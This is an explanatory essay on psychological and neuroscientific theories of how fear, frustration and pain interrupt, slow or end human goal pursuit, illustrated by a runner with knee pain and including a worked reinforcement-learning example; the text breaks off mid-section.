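# How Emotion and Pain Regulate Human Goal Pursuit

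## What it means for a feeling to restrain a goal

People have many goals, such as passing an exam, earning money or winning a race, and they rarely pursue any of them without limit. A common explanation in psychology and neuroscience is that feelings such as fear, frustration and pain interrupt an activity, slow it down or end it. For example, a runner training for a marathon sets out to run 25 kilometres, and after eight her knee begins to ache. She ignores it for a while, then shortens her stride, then walks, and at twelve kilometres she stops and takes the bus home. Most people would say that the pain stopped her. Examining whether it did requires a few definitions.

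### Goals, emotions and pain

The runner's goal is to run the marathon. *On Having a Goal* (2014) uses a definition from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who describe a goal as a mental representation of a future object that a person is committed to approaching or avoiding. The representation must also help cause what the person does now. Goal pursuit is action guided by such a representation, so it excludes mere reactions to a present stimulus, such as blinking at a puff of air. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, adds that people must have some influence over the outcome, at least in principle. The runner can want a cool, dry day for the race, but that cannot be her goal because she can't influence the weather.

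Affect is the broadest term for feelings and covers any state that feels good or bad, including emotions, moods and the unpleasantness of pain. An emotion is an episode, such as fear or anger, that changes a person's attention, bodily readiness and inclination to act in response to an event that matters to them. The runner's fear that her knee will keep her out of the race is an emotion, and it is about something specific. If she has been gloomy all week about nothing in particular, Ortony would call that a mood.

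Theorists disagree about what else an emotion must contain. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (2024) lists five typical components: an appraisal of the situation, preparation for action, bodily changes, outward expression and a subjective feeling. Ortony considers bodily changes and facial expressions typical but not necessary, because many mild emotions occur without them. Preparation for action matters most to the question of restraint. Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) base their whole account in *Impulsive action* on it, describing fear as a readiness to avoid something and anger as a readiness to be hostile.

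The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). The last part matters because people can be in pain when doctors can find no injury. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. It is not an experience, and pain and nociception can each occur without the other. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) gives phantom limb pain as a case of pain that need not come from nociception, and notes that nociception often sets off small changes of posture that the person doesn't notice. The runner may have been taking weight off her right leg for some time before she felt anything, and no feeling would have caused that change in her running.

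### Four effects on a goal

A feeling can interrupt the pursuit of a goal, slow it, end it, or drive it harder. The first twinge in the knee interrupts the runner. She loses track of her pace, looks down, and picks the pace up again a few seconds later. Wiech and Tracey (2013), in *Pain, decisions, and actions*, review evidence that pain takes attention away from other tasks, mostly when the pain is strong and the task is hard. Mild pain often makes little or no difference. *Cognitive performance in pain is predicted by effort, not goal desire* (2021) calls the effect unreliable and leaves open how much of it is automatic and how much a person can overcome by trying.

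Pain can slow a person by making her shorten her stride. Expecting something unpleasant can also slow people. According to *Action versus valence in decision making* (2014), people who anticipate a punishment respond more slowly, even when they have practised the response and know it is correct.

Ending a pursuit is less simple, because a person can stop acting on a goal without giving it up. The bus ride ended the runner's pursuit of 25 kilometres that day but only interrupted her pursuit of the marathon. Giving up the marathon would mean withdrawing her commitment as well as her effort, which psychologists call goal disengagement. A runner who rests for a month but thinks about the race every day has not disengaged. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* (2014) describes disengagement as the response that protects well-being when persistence is futile.

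Feelings can also make a person keep going. Frijda and his co-authors use the term "control precedence" for the way an emotional impulse takes priority over other actions, persists, and resumes after interruptions and obstacles. Their example is someone who keeps reproaching an opponent who has already apologised. Similarly, a runner may speed up when a rival she dislikes overtakes her, even if her knee pain would otherwise have slowed her to a walk.

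From here on, to "check" a goal means to interrupt, slow or end its pursuit. Driving a goal harder is not a check, but one feeling can check one goal while driving another. Fear of an attacker ends a pleasant walk and powers the sprint that follows. Back pain keeps someone from going to the cinema and strengthens the pursuit of relief. Whether fear or pain acts as a check therefore depends on the goal. Emotions can also act on each other. Frijda and colleagues describe a readiness to stop or weaken an action already under way, which arises when a person sees that the action will have unwanted consequences. For example, someone about to shout at a stranger might hold back after noticing how large the stranger is.

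### Costs and stops

There are two quite different ways in which a feeling might hold someone back. It might count as a cost, which the person sets against the gain. Models of choice that Wiech and Tracey discuss put this as a subtraction:

value of an action = value of its outcome − its costs

Pain enters on the right-hand side. On an ordinary training run the outcome is worth little, so a moderate ache is enough to make the total negative. The same ache might not be enough two kilometres from the end of the marathon, when the outcome is worth more. If pain works only in this way, then however bad it is, a large enough gain would keep the runner going.

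Alternatively, the feeling may stop the action regardless of the gain. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012) distinguishes a flexible system, which learns what each action brings, from hard-wired reactions that link an expected punishment directly to holding back. Normally the two favour the same choice, so the hard-wired reaction is visible only when holding back is a mistake. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* (2020) gives an everyday example: a person who has learned that a car horn often comes before an accident may freeze on hearing one, without comparing the benefits of standing still with those of jumping clear. Yet even these reactions are rarely absolute. With clear instructions and plenty of practice, people in such experiments choose correctly more than 95% of the time, and the expected punishment mainly slows them down.

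Raising the gain can, in principle, show whether a feeling only weighs against a goal or stops the person from pursuing it at all. If the person starts again, the feeling only weighed against the goal. If no increase makes any difference, the feeling begins to look like a stop, although one that weighed very heavily would look the same until someone offered enough. Research on animals has the same ambiguity. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) reports that mild and moderate punishments suppress a rewarded action only partly, sometimes less and less over time, while severe ones suppress it completely and permanently. An animal that never presses the lever again may be unable to bring itself to press, or the food may simply not be worth the shock.

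Some philosophers hold that a pain is a kind of command, roughly "protect this body part". Klein and Martínez defend this view in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity* and argue that commands come in degrees, so a pain doesn't have to stop whatever the person is doing. They compare pains to calls on Autovon, a Cold War telephone network on which callers could choose a level of precedence and a higher call could cut off a lower one. An ache in the toe becomes less urgent when a bear appears, because the bear now takes priority, even though the ache may be just as intense as before.

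Wiech and Tracey give a similar example, in which the joint pain of a first run hardly matters to someone escaping from an assailant. Extreme threat can also reduce the pain itself, so a person who keeps running may be putting escape ahead of the pain, or may be feeling less pain.

### How a check can fail

A check fails when a feeling that would normally restrain an action does not. "Fails" is meant neutrally, since it is good that people can run out of a burning building on a sprained ankle. A check can fail in four ways, and the example of the runner can illustrate all of them.

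The pain signal may be absent. If she took painkillers before setting out, or is one of the few people who have never been able to feel pain, her knee can get worse without hurting.

A person may feel pain without being bothered by it. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia react weakly to pain and have little motivation to avoid it, and Wiech and Tracey note that these people are often severely injured as a result. Colin Klein argues in *Pain vs Suffering* that being in pain and suffering from it are separate states, even though they nearly always occur together.

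She may also feel the pain and dislike it as much as anyone would, but blame her mattress instead of her running. The mistake is easy to make when the knee hurts only the next morning, or only after one run in ten. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, argue that when an action is rarely punished, some people keep incurring punishments "that they neither like nor want". Delay may have a similar effect. According to the 2018 review of punishment, the shock in laboratory models of addiction comes at once, whereas illness or prison may reach a human drug user much later. It is still not known whether people and animals learn from delayed punishments in the same way as from immediate ones.

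Finally, she may feel the pain, know that running causes it, and feel deterred, but run anyway. *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior* (2023) cites experiments in which a competing goal, such as winning money, reduced people's avoidance without necessarily reducing their fear.

Researchers who study people who persist in harmful actions have drawn up similar lists. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, list several possible explanations: a weak tendency to inhibit behaviour, a weak dislike of the punishment, a dominant interest in the reward, and a failure to learn which action brings the harm. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, ask whether such people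 fail to learn from consequences, misjudge how bad those consequences are, or struggle to act on what they know. The word "overruled" fits the last possibility poorly because it suggests a decision. Some people may know that an action harms them and mind the harm, yet this knowledge doesn't affect what they do. Strong habits might work like this too.

These cases call for different remedies, even though they look identical to an onlooker because the runner keeps running in each. A physiotherapist's explanation might be all that the runner who blames the mattress needs, but it would not help the one who already knows the cause.

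### What would count as evidence

The runner felt pain in her knee, stopped, and would say she stopped because of the pain, but this is only weak evidence that the pain made her stop. Whatever is wrong with the knee causes the pain, but it may also make the joint unstable, which could have forced her to stop even if she had felt nothing. Pain and stopping would be correlated under either explanation.

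A better test is to change the feeling, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* (2017) made volunteers anxious by threatening them with electric shocks, and they became slower to respond in a task where they had to respond to avoid a punishment. Experimenters can also weaken a feeling, usually with drugs. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drug, restore behaviour that punishment has suppressed in several species, at doses that don't affect unpunished behaviour. The comparison with unpunished behaviour is needed to rule out the possibility that the drug just makes the animals more active.

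Even this result does not show that the animals were less afraid. The same drugs help animals learn actions that avoid a shock, which is hard to explain if the shock no longer matters to them. The reviewers suspect that the drugs act directly on the suppression of behaviour. An experiment of this kind therefore has to show that the feeling changed as well as the behaviour, and with people the obvious way is to ask them. Raja and colleagues state that nobody can infer pain from the activity of sensory neurons alone, and that a person's report of pain deserves respect.

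People are less reliable when they report what their feelings make them do. Questionnaires on sensitivity to punishment use statements such as "I worry about making mistakes", and researchers then correlate the answers with behaviour or brain activity. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues object that someone may score low because punishment does not bother them or because rewards interest them more, and this method does not show which. Leontyev and Yamauchi (2025) note in *Core components of emotional impulsivity* that studies outside clinical groups have found few correlations between how impulsive people say their emotions make them and how impulsively they behave in tests.

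Behaviour alone can also mislead. Suppose a rat gets a shock whenever it presses a lever for food, and starts pressing less. It may have learned that pressing brings the shock, or it may be afraid of the whole cage and so do less of everything. Or the shock may have become a sign that no food is coming. In experiments where a shock signalled that food was available, animals pressed more.

### Other limits on what people pursue

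People also stop for reasons that have little to do with fear, frustration or pain. For a runner, the most obvious is fatigue, though it is partly a feeling itself. Another is satiation, as when a person who has eaten enough stops looking for food. Ortony observes that goals in general work similarly, since the wants behind them go away once people get what they wanted. He contrasts these with standing wants, such as wanting people to tell the truth, which no single event satisfies.

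Rival goals limit each other even when nothing hurts. The runner has a job, and perhaps a sister who is getting married on the day of the race. Other people also set limits, through fines, threats, criticism, exclusion and imprisonment. Some of these depend on feelings, since a fine deters only people who mind paying it, but a locked door stops people whatever they feel. Many goals end because the person can't continue, as when the money runs out or the race is full. Sometimes information is enough to change what someone does. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions in the Origin and Control* (2020) describes someone who feels like hitting a broken coffee machine and checks whether it is plugged in. A runner whose knee has never hurt might cancel her race because of a bad scan, and it would take further work to find out whether fear played any part in her decision.

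## Theories of how emotion regulates goal pursuit

A full stomach or a locked door can end the pursuit of a goal without the person feeling anything, so a theory of emotion has to explain what feelings add. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave an early and influential answer, describing emotion as a mechanism that interrupts whatever a person is doing when an urgent need arises.

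### Simon's interrupt theory

Simon was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that the first computer simulations of human thought had no emotions, and that people almost always act from several motives at once. Simon accepted this as a fair description of the programs of the day, but he wanted to show that a theory of thinking as information processing could accommodate both emotion and multiple motives. He said his subject was human behaviour, not the abilities of computers.

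Simon began with the limits of attention. In a tenth of a second, about the time the simplest reflex takes, mental processes can affect only a few items in memory, perhaps seven. Longer stretches of thought are sequences of these small steps, so a person can attend to very little at once. Simon also doubted that a mind doing many things in parallel could behave coherently, because interdependent parts need a coordinator, which would itself have to work through its tasks one by one.

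A processor of this kind needs a plan with levels. Simon's example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street: step left, step right, check whether the block has ended, cross the intersection, and repeat until the right block appears. Each small routine runs as part of a larger one, so every step serves the goal at the top. Each routine also needs a condition for stopping, and Simon listed four. The person may reach the goal, get close enough to it ("satisficing"), run out of time ("impatience"), or try every method on a list without success ("discouragement"). Despite their names, the last two require no feeling, because a clock and a checklist would be enough to detect them.

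Pursuing many goals doesn't require emotion. A person can pursue them in turn, or give each a fixed share of the day, as people do with sleep. A single goal can also include several conditions. In Simon's example, a gentleman wants a dinner that is cooked and legally bought, and he wants to eat it with a knife and fork while wearing his dinner jacket.

Working through a queue of goals one at a time fails when something urgent comes up. Someone writing a letter when the curtains catch fire has to deal with the fire before finishing the letter. Simon concluded that people need a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions during the main activity and can interrupt it when it finds one. He thought three things could trigger an interruption: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and memories that arouse anxiety. Thirst, for example, grows with time since the last drink and interrupts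 the main activity once it passes a threshold.

Simon identified emotion with this interrupt system. A loud bang, for example, replaces the current activity with a new one, arouses the body and produces a feeling. Simon held that the interruption in the brain comes first and causes the bodily arousal. He assumed that the arousal causes the feeling, and otherwise left feelings out of the theory. This order is awkward for the idea that feelings restrain people, because the runner with the aching knee would break stride before she felt alarmed, and her alarm would be a by-product of whatever made her break stride.

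A person can return to an interrupted activity once the emergency is over. Simon thought most interruptions help. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and carries out a long, useful routine. Harm comes from triggers that are both intense and persistent, because they keep interrupting the person's response to them, and the person never gets organised enough to deal with the problem. Practice usually reduces the need for interruption. A beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can do both and shows less emotion.

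He also expected that a stronger drive would make a person or an animal harder to interrupt. For example, a very hungry rat in a maze should take less notice of the places where it gets shocked than a mildly hungry one. If so, a person or an animal with a strong enough goal can keep pursuing it despite the interrupt.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed Simon's idea into a theory in which emotions occur when a person's goals are interrupted or conflict with each other. They proposed that an emotion arises whenever the chance of reaching a goal changes noticeably. People feel good when the chance improves, which usually encourages them to keep trying, and feel bad when it drops, which leads them to work on the problem or give up.

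### Carver and Scheier's two loops

People also feel bad when their work is going slowly, even if nothing has interrupted them. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier explain these feelings with feedback loops, an idea that comes partly from the mechanical governors that regulate engine speed. *Self-Regulation Processes and Health* (Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues, 2006), a review that Carver and Scheier co-wrote, describes how such a loop works. A person perceives the present state, compares it with a goal, and acts to reduce any difference. If the comparison is with something the person wants to avoid, they act to increase the difference instead.

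In this theory, goals form a hierarchy. Someone who wants to be healthy may decide to exercise every day, and therefore to jog for an hour this evening. Replacing the jog with a swim would not change the goal of health. Goals near the top are closer to a person's sense of who they are and generally matter more.

Carver and Scheier's theory has one feedback loop that measures a person's distance from a goal and a second that produces feelings. The second loop compares how fast the person is approaching the goal with how fast they want or expect to approach it. Progress slower than this standard feels bad, and faster progress feels good.

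Suppose a student has ten days to write a 100-page draft and wants to write 10 pages a day. On Monday she writes 6. The distance loop shows that 94 pages remain, so she has to keep writing. The speed loop gives:

6 pages written − 10 pages wanted = −4

She feels bad, and Carver and Scheier predict that she will try harder. On Tuesday she starts early, cancels lunch with a friend and writes 13:

13 pages written − 10 pages wanted = +3

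Now she feels good, even though she has written 19 pages in two days and should have written 20, because the feeling depends on her speed. If she had raised Tuesday's target to 14 to make up for Monday, the same 13 pages would have felt mildly disappointing. On Wednesday she coasts, meaning she eases off because things are going well. She writes 7 pages and has lunch with the friend after all.

Then she reaches a difficult chapter. From Thursday to Saturday she works longer hours but writes only 6 pages a day, which brings her total to 44. On Saturday evening the speed loop gives −4, as it did on Monday, but she may react differently. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, people who run into difficulty stop from time to time and judge their chances, using memories of similar attempts, comparisons with other people and ideas for a new approach. On Monday the student expected to succeed. Now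 she has four days to write 56 pages, or 14 a day, which is more than she has written on any day so far. If she expects to fail, she will tend to stop trying, and may also give up the goal. If her supervisor gives her another week, she needs only about 5 pages a day, and she could respond to the same bad feeling by going back to work.

Carver and Scheier's student works harder when she feels bad, slows down when she feels good, and quits when she expects to fail. This is nearly the reverse of the common explanation, in which bad feelings make people slow down or stop. Her feelings and her expectations aren't completely separate, since Rasmussen and colleagues think that doubt grows as feelings get worse. Still, researchers who measured only her mood could not predict what she would do next.

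Carver later combined the theory with Simon's. A bad feeling about one goal signals that it should take priority over the others, while a good feeling frees attention for other goals. The student's coasting on Wednesday makes more sense if the friendship is also one of her goals, though it would look lazy if the draft were her only one.

*Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) tested coasting, the least intuitive part of the theory, by following 24 people, half of them with bipolar disorder, for 21 days. Each person chose three goals, such as eating two healthy meals a day. Three times a day they rated, from 0 to 4, how much effort they had made, how much closer they had come to each goal, and how much progress they expected by the next report. Later effort rose by about a quarter of a point when progress fell one point short of expectation,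 and dropped by about a third of a point when progress exceeded expectation by one point. People with bipolar disorder coasted less than the others.

The pattern fits the theory, but the questions covered progress and effort, not feelings, so the study doesn't show whether affect contributed to the pattern. Regression to the mean could also explain the coasting. Someone who happens to work unusually hard one morning will probably make more progress than expected, and will probably work less hard in the afternoon simply because such mornings are rare.

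Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people feedback about their progress. *On the mechanics of goal striving*, by Thürmer, Scheier and Carver, reports that people who were doing better than they needed to on one goal then performed worse on it and better on an alternative goal. Positive feedback also made people feel better, and a further experiment suggested that this feeling was a cause of both changes in performance. These experiments support the theory more directly than the diary study does, at least for good feelings.

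*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* adds that approaching something good and avoiding something bad can each produce both positive and negative feelings. A person escaping a threat faster than necessary should feel relief and slow down, much as the student did on Wednesday.

### The behavioural inhibition system

The action that leads to a goal often also leads towards harm, which psychologists call an approach-avoidance conflict. The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray argued that a set of brain structures called the behavioural inhibition system holds behaviour back in such cases. In *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, Pickering and Corr trace the theory from Gray's work of 1976 and 1982 to a major revision he published with Neil McNaughton in 2000. The system responded mainly to signs of punishment in the older version, but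 responds to conflict between goals in the revised one.

The revised theory has three systems. One drives people towards rewards such as food. Another makes them fight, flee or freeze when they face danger. The third, the behavioural inhibition system, becomes active when the other two conflict with similar strength, or when any two goals conflict, which can happen even when both are attractive, as with two good job offers.

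A walker who wants to take a short cut across a field and then sees a bull in it is in this position. The system stops her at the gate, inhibiting both crossing and retreating. Her arousal rises and she assesses the risk. She looks for a second way out, watches whether the bull is moving, takes a few steps and stops again, and tries to remember what happened the last time she met a bull. Gray and McNaughton call this state "anxiety". They also suppose that the system gives the danger more weight while the conflict lasts, so a walker who hesitates for long will tend to turn back.

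Fear, in their terms, moves a person away from danger, while anxiety makes a person cautious about moving towards it. In everyday speech people often use the words interchangeably, but the distinction affects what counts as a check. If the bull charges, the walker has nothing left to weigh up, and fear makes her abandon the walk and run. Anxiety slows the walk while she finds out more, and she may still cross the field.

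People do much of their risk assessment in their heads. The walker can keep thinking about the bull that night, and someone deciding whether to leave a job can worry about it for months. By then, worrying no longer provides new information, though it may still delay the decision.

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from rodents and from the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. More recent work compares rodents and people facing real, robotic or virtual predators, sometimes using electric shocks to make a harmless image threatening. These studies can show that conflict produces caution and which brain areas are involved, but not what a rat feels. Someone could accept the whole theory and still agree with Simon that the feeling comes afterwards.

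### Learning from feelings and anticipating them

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* that the main function of emotion is not to drive behaviour directly. They think emotions do this only occasionally, and often with bad results. Most people would say that fear made the walker run from the bull, an explanation of the kind they call direct causation.

Their main objection is that conscious emotion is too slow to cause an urgent response. They imagine an early human who meets a tiger. If a conscious feeling of fear had to make the person flee, the person would need to recognise the animal, judge the danger, become physically aroused, register the arousal as fear, and only then run. They estimate that this would take at least seconds, and perhaps minutes. A simple reaction that the tiger is bad, which they call "automatic affect", takes about a tenth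 of a second. It need not be conscious, so it is not always a feeling in the ordinary sense. The person is already running by the time they feel afraid.

Baumeister and colleagues also object that people often feel an emotion and do nothing about it, and that one emotion can lead to many different actions. They add that acting in the heat of the moment is often foolish, and that natural selection should not have preserved emotions whose main effect was foolish behaviour. This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, the economist Robert Frank has argued that emotional behaviour that harms a person can also benefit them socially. Someone known to take revenge however much it harms them may seldom have to, because others take care not to provoke them.

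Baumeister and colleagues propose instead that the function of emotion is learning. Someone who hurts a friend feels guilty, goes over what happened and works out what to do differently. The next time a similar situation arises, a brief twinge of guilt is enough to steer them away from repeating the mistake. The emotion followed the first action and influenced the second through memory. Baumeister and colleagues describe the lesson as a change to an if-then rule, such as "if I am tired, I don't answer his messages until morning". The twinge resembles the bodily signal left over from past outcomes in the somatic marker hypothesis, a theory based on patients with brain damage.

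People also learn to predict their feelings and choose accordingly. A runner with mild knee pain might stop at twelve kilometres because she remembers the spring when she ignored an ache and then couldn't run for six weeks. She stops to avoid the misery she expects later, so how she feels at that moment doesn't fully explain her decision.

Anticipated emotion can also make a current emotion falsely appear to cause behavior directly. For example, sadness might give a man a reason to improve his mood, and he might then buy an expensive coat because he expects it to cheer him up. Someone unaware of that expectation could conclude that sadness directly caused the purchase.

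Baumeister and colleagues use the theory to explain why people can't switch their emotions off at will. If a guilty person could simply decide to stop feeling guilty, guilt would give them no reason to behave better. In their words, "the purpose of emotions is to control you". They see Carver and Scheier as allies because both theories treat emotion as feedback about how things are going. Carver and Scheier focus mostly on how a feeling changes effort in the next few hours, while Baumeister and colleagues focus mostly on how it changes what a person does the next time.

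A later meta-analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?*, compared the two positions. Only 22% of the tests of current emotion were significant. Researchers had rarely tested anticipated emotion, but 87% of those tests were significant. This gap counts against the assumption that people's current emotions explain their current behavior.

This comparison has weaknesses, though. DeWall, who led the analysis, had co-written the 2007 article. Counting significant results also treats a small study that missed a real effect as if it had found no effect. If current emotion never had any effect, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant by chance. Where only a few tests exist, unpublished failures can easily distort the percentage. Finally, the analysis covered social behaviour and judgement, which differ from persisting with a goal such as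 finishing a run or a thesis.

### Emotions without fixed effects

Some psychologists make the more basic objection that "fear" may not be the kind of thing that has a standard effect. They think people construct emotions from simpler ingredients. James Russell's well-known 2003 version of this view starts from core affect, a conscious state that varies only in how pleasant and how arousing it is. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who also defends this approach, argues that the brain makes sense of bodily sensations by using concepts learned from past experience. A pounding heart may be part of fear before an operation and part of excitement before a first date.

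Cases of fear may differ as much as the situations in which they occur. One frightened person runs, another keeps still, a third makes a joke, and a fourth stays up all night checking the figures in a loan application. In the last case, fear drives the pursuit of a goal. If cases do vary this much, fear has no single general effect on goals.

*On emotion specificity in decision making* defends the opposite position, under the slogan that feeling is for doing. It treats emotions as motivational processes with "clear, stable and quite predictable" consequences. The two sides may disagree less about how people will behave than their slogans suggest. Frijda describes anger as a readiness to be hostile, which a person could express by shouting, writing a cold letter or staying silent for a long time. Baumeister and colleagues take a middle position, that a quick reaction pushes a person towards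 or away from something and the situation determines exactly what they do.

*The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of how emotions affect helpful behaviour, responded to inconsistent findings in earlier studies. This inconsistency gives the constructionists some support, since one would expect it if an emotion's effects depend mostly on context. But incidental emotions have nothing to do with the task, as when a sad film puts people in a low mood before someone asks them for a donation. The inconsistency is therefore weak evidence against Carver and Scheier's theory, which concerns feelings about progress towards a particular goal, or Gray and McNaughton's, in which anxiety comes from a particular conflict.

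Baumeister and colleagues read Russell as saying that what often matters in an emotion is whether it feels good or bad. Despite the objection, unpleasantness could therefore have fairly regular effects even if fear, guilt and anger do not.

### Where the predictions differ

The theories make the same predictions in many ordinary cases, so testing them requires situations where their predictions differ, such as when people learn that they are ahead of schedule. Carver and Scheier expect people to ease off, whereas Oatley and Johnson-Laird expect the good feeling to encourage them. Baumeister and colleagues expect success to strengthen whatever rule produced it, so that people do the same thing next time. The experiments by Thürmer and colleagues support Carver and Scheier's prediction for the short term, when another goal is available. Success could still make people more likely to choose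 the same method a month later.

The theories also disagree about how people respond to setbacks. Carver and Scheier predict that people will try harder after a setback as long as they expect to succeed. Theories in Gray's tradition treat the loss of an expected reward as a kind of punishment, which should make people withdraw.

The best test of the behavioural inhibition system is to compare how an animal responds to danger with and without a reward. If food and the smell of a predator are in the same place, the animal should creep forward, stop and look around. If only the smell is there, it should just leave. Simon's theory does not predict this difference, because a strong enough alarm would interrupt the animal in both cases.

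An experimenter could also dull a feeling without changing what the person knows. If the feeling itself restrains behaviour, the person should become bolder at once. Baumeister and colleagues would expect less change in familiar situations, where old lessons still apply, and more trouble learning from new mistakes. For Simon, dulling a feeling that arrives after the interruption should not affect the interruption. An experiment with benzodiazepines would not show which theory is right, because the drugs may act directly on the suppression of behaviour.

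Researchers can more simply change what people expect to feel, by persuading volunteers that a pill will keep their mood from changing for the next hour. If sadness directly causes volunteers to buy a coat, the pill should make no difference. If they buy coats to cheer themselves up, they should stop doing so after taking the pill, because they believe that buying a coat won't improve their mood.

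Researchers can test the constructionist view by measuring how much knowing a person's emotion improves a prediction of their behaviour when everything about the situation is already known. If knowing that the person is afraid rarely improves the prediction, fear has no substantial general effect. In Carver and Scheier's theory, a bad feeling can lead either to more effort or to quitting, so almost any behaviour after a setback would fit the theory unless researchers measure the person's expectation of success beforehand.

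## How pain teaches avoidance and competes with other goals

Expectations affect how people learn from pain as well as how they respond to setbacks. People learn little from a burn they saw coming, but an unexpected one can change what they do for years. In *Pain*, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour (2019) bases a model on this difference, treating pain as a signal for learning and control. A child who touches a hot stove limits the burn by pulling her hand away, but in Seymour's view, most of the benefit comes from her not touching stoves later. Baumeister and colleagues see guilt similarly, as mainly useful for the next occasion.

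### The prediction-error rule

It is easy to learn from a hot stove because the pain comes at once. If someone does five things in a row and then gets hurt, it is much harder to tell which of the five was the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Seymour's solution comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how to learn from reward and punishment by trial and error. The learner keeps an estimate of how good or bad each situation is and corrects it whenever it turns out to be wrong. Seymour describes the rule in words, and its standard form is:

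V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the present situation, or "state", and s′ is the state that comes next.
- V(s) is the value the learner predicts for the present state, which is negative if they expect pain. V(s′) is the predicted value of the next state.
- r is the outcome on reaching the next state: negative for pain, positive for a reward and zero for neither.
- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later outcomes count compared with immediate ones.
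- α (alpha), the learning rate, is also between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves each time.

The arrow means the new estimate replaces the old one. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is negative when things turn out worse than expected.

Suppose a volunteer hears a tone for the first time and expects nothing from it. She then gets a shock with a value of −10, and the trial ends, so V(s′) is 0 and γ makes no difference. The learning rate is 0.5.

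Trial 1: error = −10 + 0 − 0 = −10, so V(tone) = 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5

Trial 2: error = −10 + 0 − (−5) = −5, so V(tone) = −5 + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5

Trial 3: error = −10 + 0 − (−7.5) = −2.5, so V(tone) = −7.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −8.75

The shocks are equally strong, but each one changes her estimate half as much as the one before, because she increasingly expects it.

On the fourth trial a light comes on before the tone. Nothing hurts her between the light and the tone, so r is 0, but the tone now has a value of −8.75. If γ is 0.9, the error for the light is 0.9 × (−8.75), or about −7.9, and the light's value drops from 0 to about −3.9 before that trial's shock arrives. Over many trials the prediction moves back to the earliest reliable sign of pain, which gives her the most time to act.

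If the experimenter had instead disconnected the electrodes after the third trial and played the tone alone, the error would have been +8.75 and the tone's value would have risen to about −4.4. She would unlearn her fear by hearing the tone without getting hurt. Someone who leaves the room whenever the tone starts has no chance to learn that it is now harmless.

The rule is too simple because it leaves out the unpleasantness of waiting for pain, which Seymour calls "dread". Because γ discounts future pain, a distant pain should bother people less than a near one, yet many people choose to have an unavoidable dental procedure early so they can stop worrying about it. Seymour cites evidence that dread and discounting combine, so that a future pain seems worst at some intermediate delay.

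### Automatic reactions and learned actions

Some reactions to pain need no learning. They begin within a few hundred milliseconds and can override whatever the person is doing. Through Pavlovian learning, a cue that predicts pain, such as a tone before a shock, comes to trigger such reactions in advance. For example, the eye blinks before a shock to the eyelid, or the leg bends before a shock to the foot. These reactions prepare the body for harm but generally don't change the chance that it will happen.

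In instrumental learning, people learn which actions to take from their results. A volunteer who finds that a button cancels the shock will press it when she hears the warning tone. Seymour reports evidence that people learn two values for each action, one for the pain it may bring and one for the relief, and that artificial agents designed this way learn more safely. People can also reason about pain, as when a child avoids a stove because her father warned her about it. Once a way of avoiding pain works reliably, it becomes a habit, and the person no longer has to think about it.

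An automatic reaction can interfere with a more important action. Someone carrying a hot pan across the kitchen has a reflex to drop it, but needs to hold on until he reaches the counter. Seymour argues that the brain cannot easily block only the reflex, because the reflex branches off early in the pain pathway. Instead, the brain has to weaken the incoming signals at or near the spinal cord, which also weakens the pain. If he is right, people should feel less pain when they pursue a goal that requires them to ignore it.

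Wiech and Tracey describe an older theory in which people learn avoidance in two stages. They first learn to fear a cue, then find that avoiding it makes the fear go away. This relief rewards the avoidance, which can continue long after the danger has passed. Avoidance also spreads, so someone who felt a shooting pain while bending over may stop making similar movements that have never hurt. *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior* describes this as useful in moderation, because people don't have to be hurt by each dangerous movement to learn to avoid it. In chronic pain, it can also lead people to give up harmless activities.

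None of this shows that the feeling of pain causes the learning. The fastest reactions use nociceptive signals from the earliest parts of the pathway, and Seymour allows that different kinds of learning may use different signals. He argues that conscious pain must at least affect deliberate choices, because people would choose to avoid it in future even if it were an epiphenomenon. But an epiphenomenon is by definition a by-product with no effects, so it could not cause avoidance. People do plan around pains they remember. That is a better reason to think the feeling matters, though it is hard to separate the feeling from the brain activity that accompanies it.

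### Looking for the error signal

If people learn from pain in this way, something in the brain should respond to the difference between expected and actual pain. Experimenters looked for this response by scanning 26 volunteers, three of whom they later excluded for doing poorly at the task. Each volunteer made 150 choices between two shapes. Either choice could lead to painful heat on the forearm, and the probabilities drifted, so the volunteers had to keep learning. They switched shapes after about 40% of painful outcomes, but after only 6% of painless ones.

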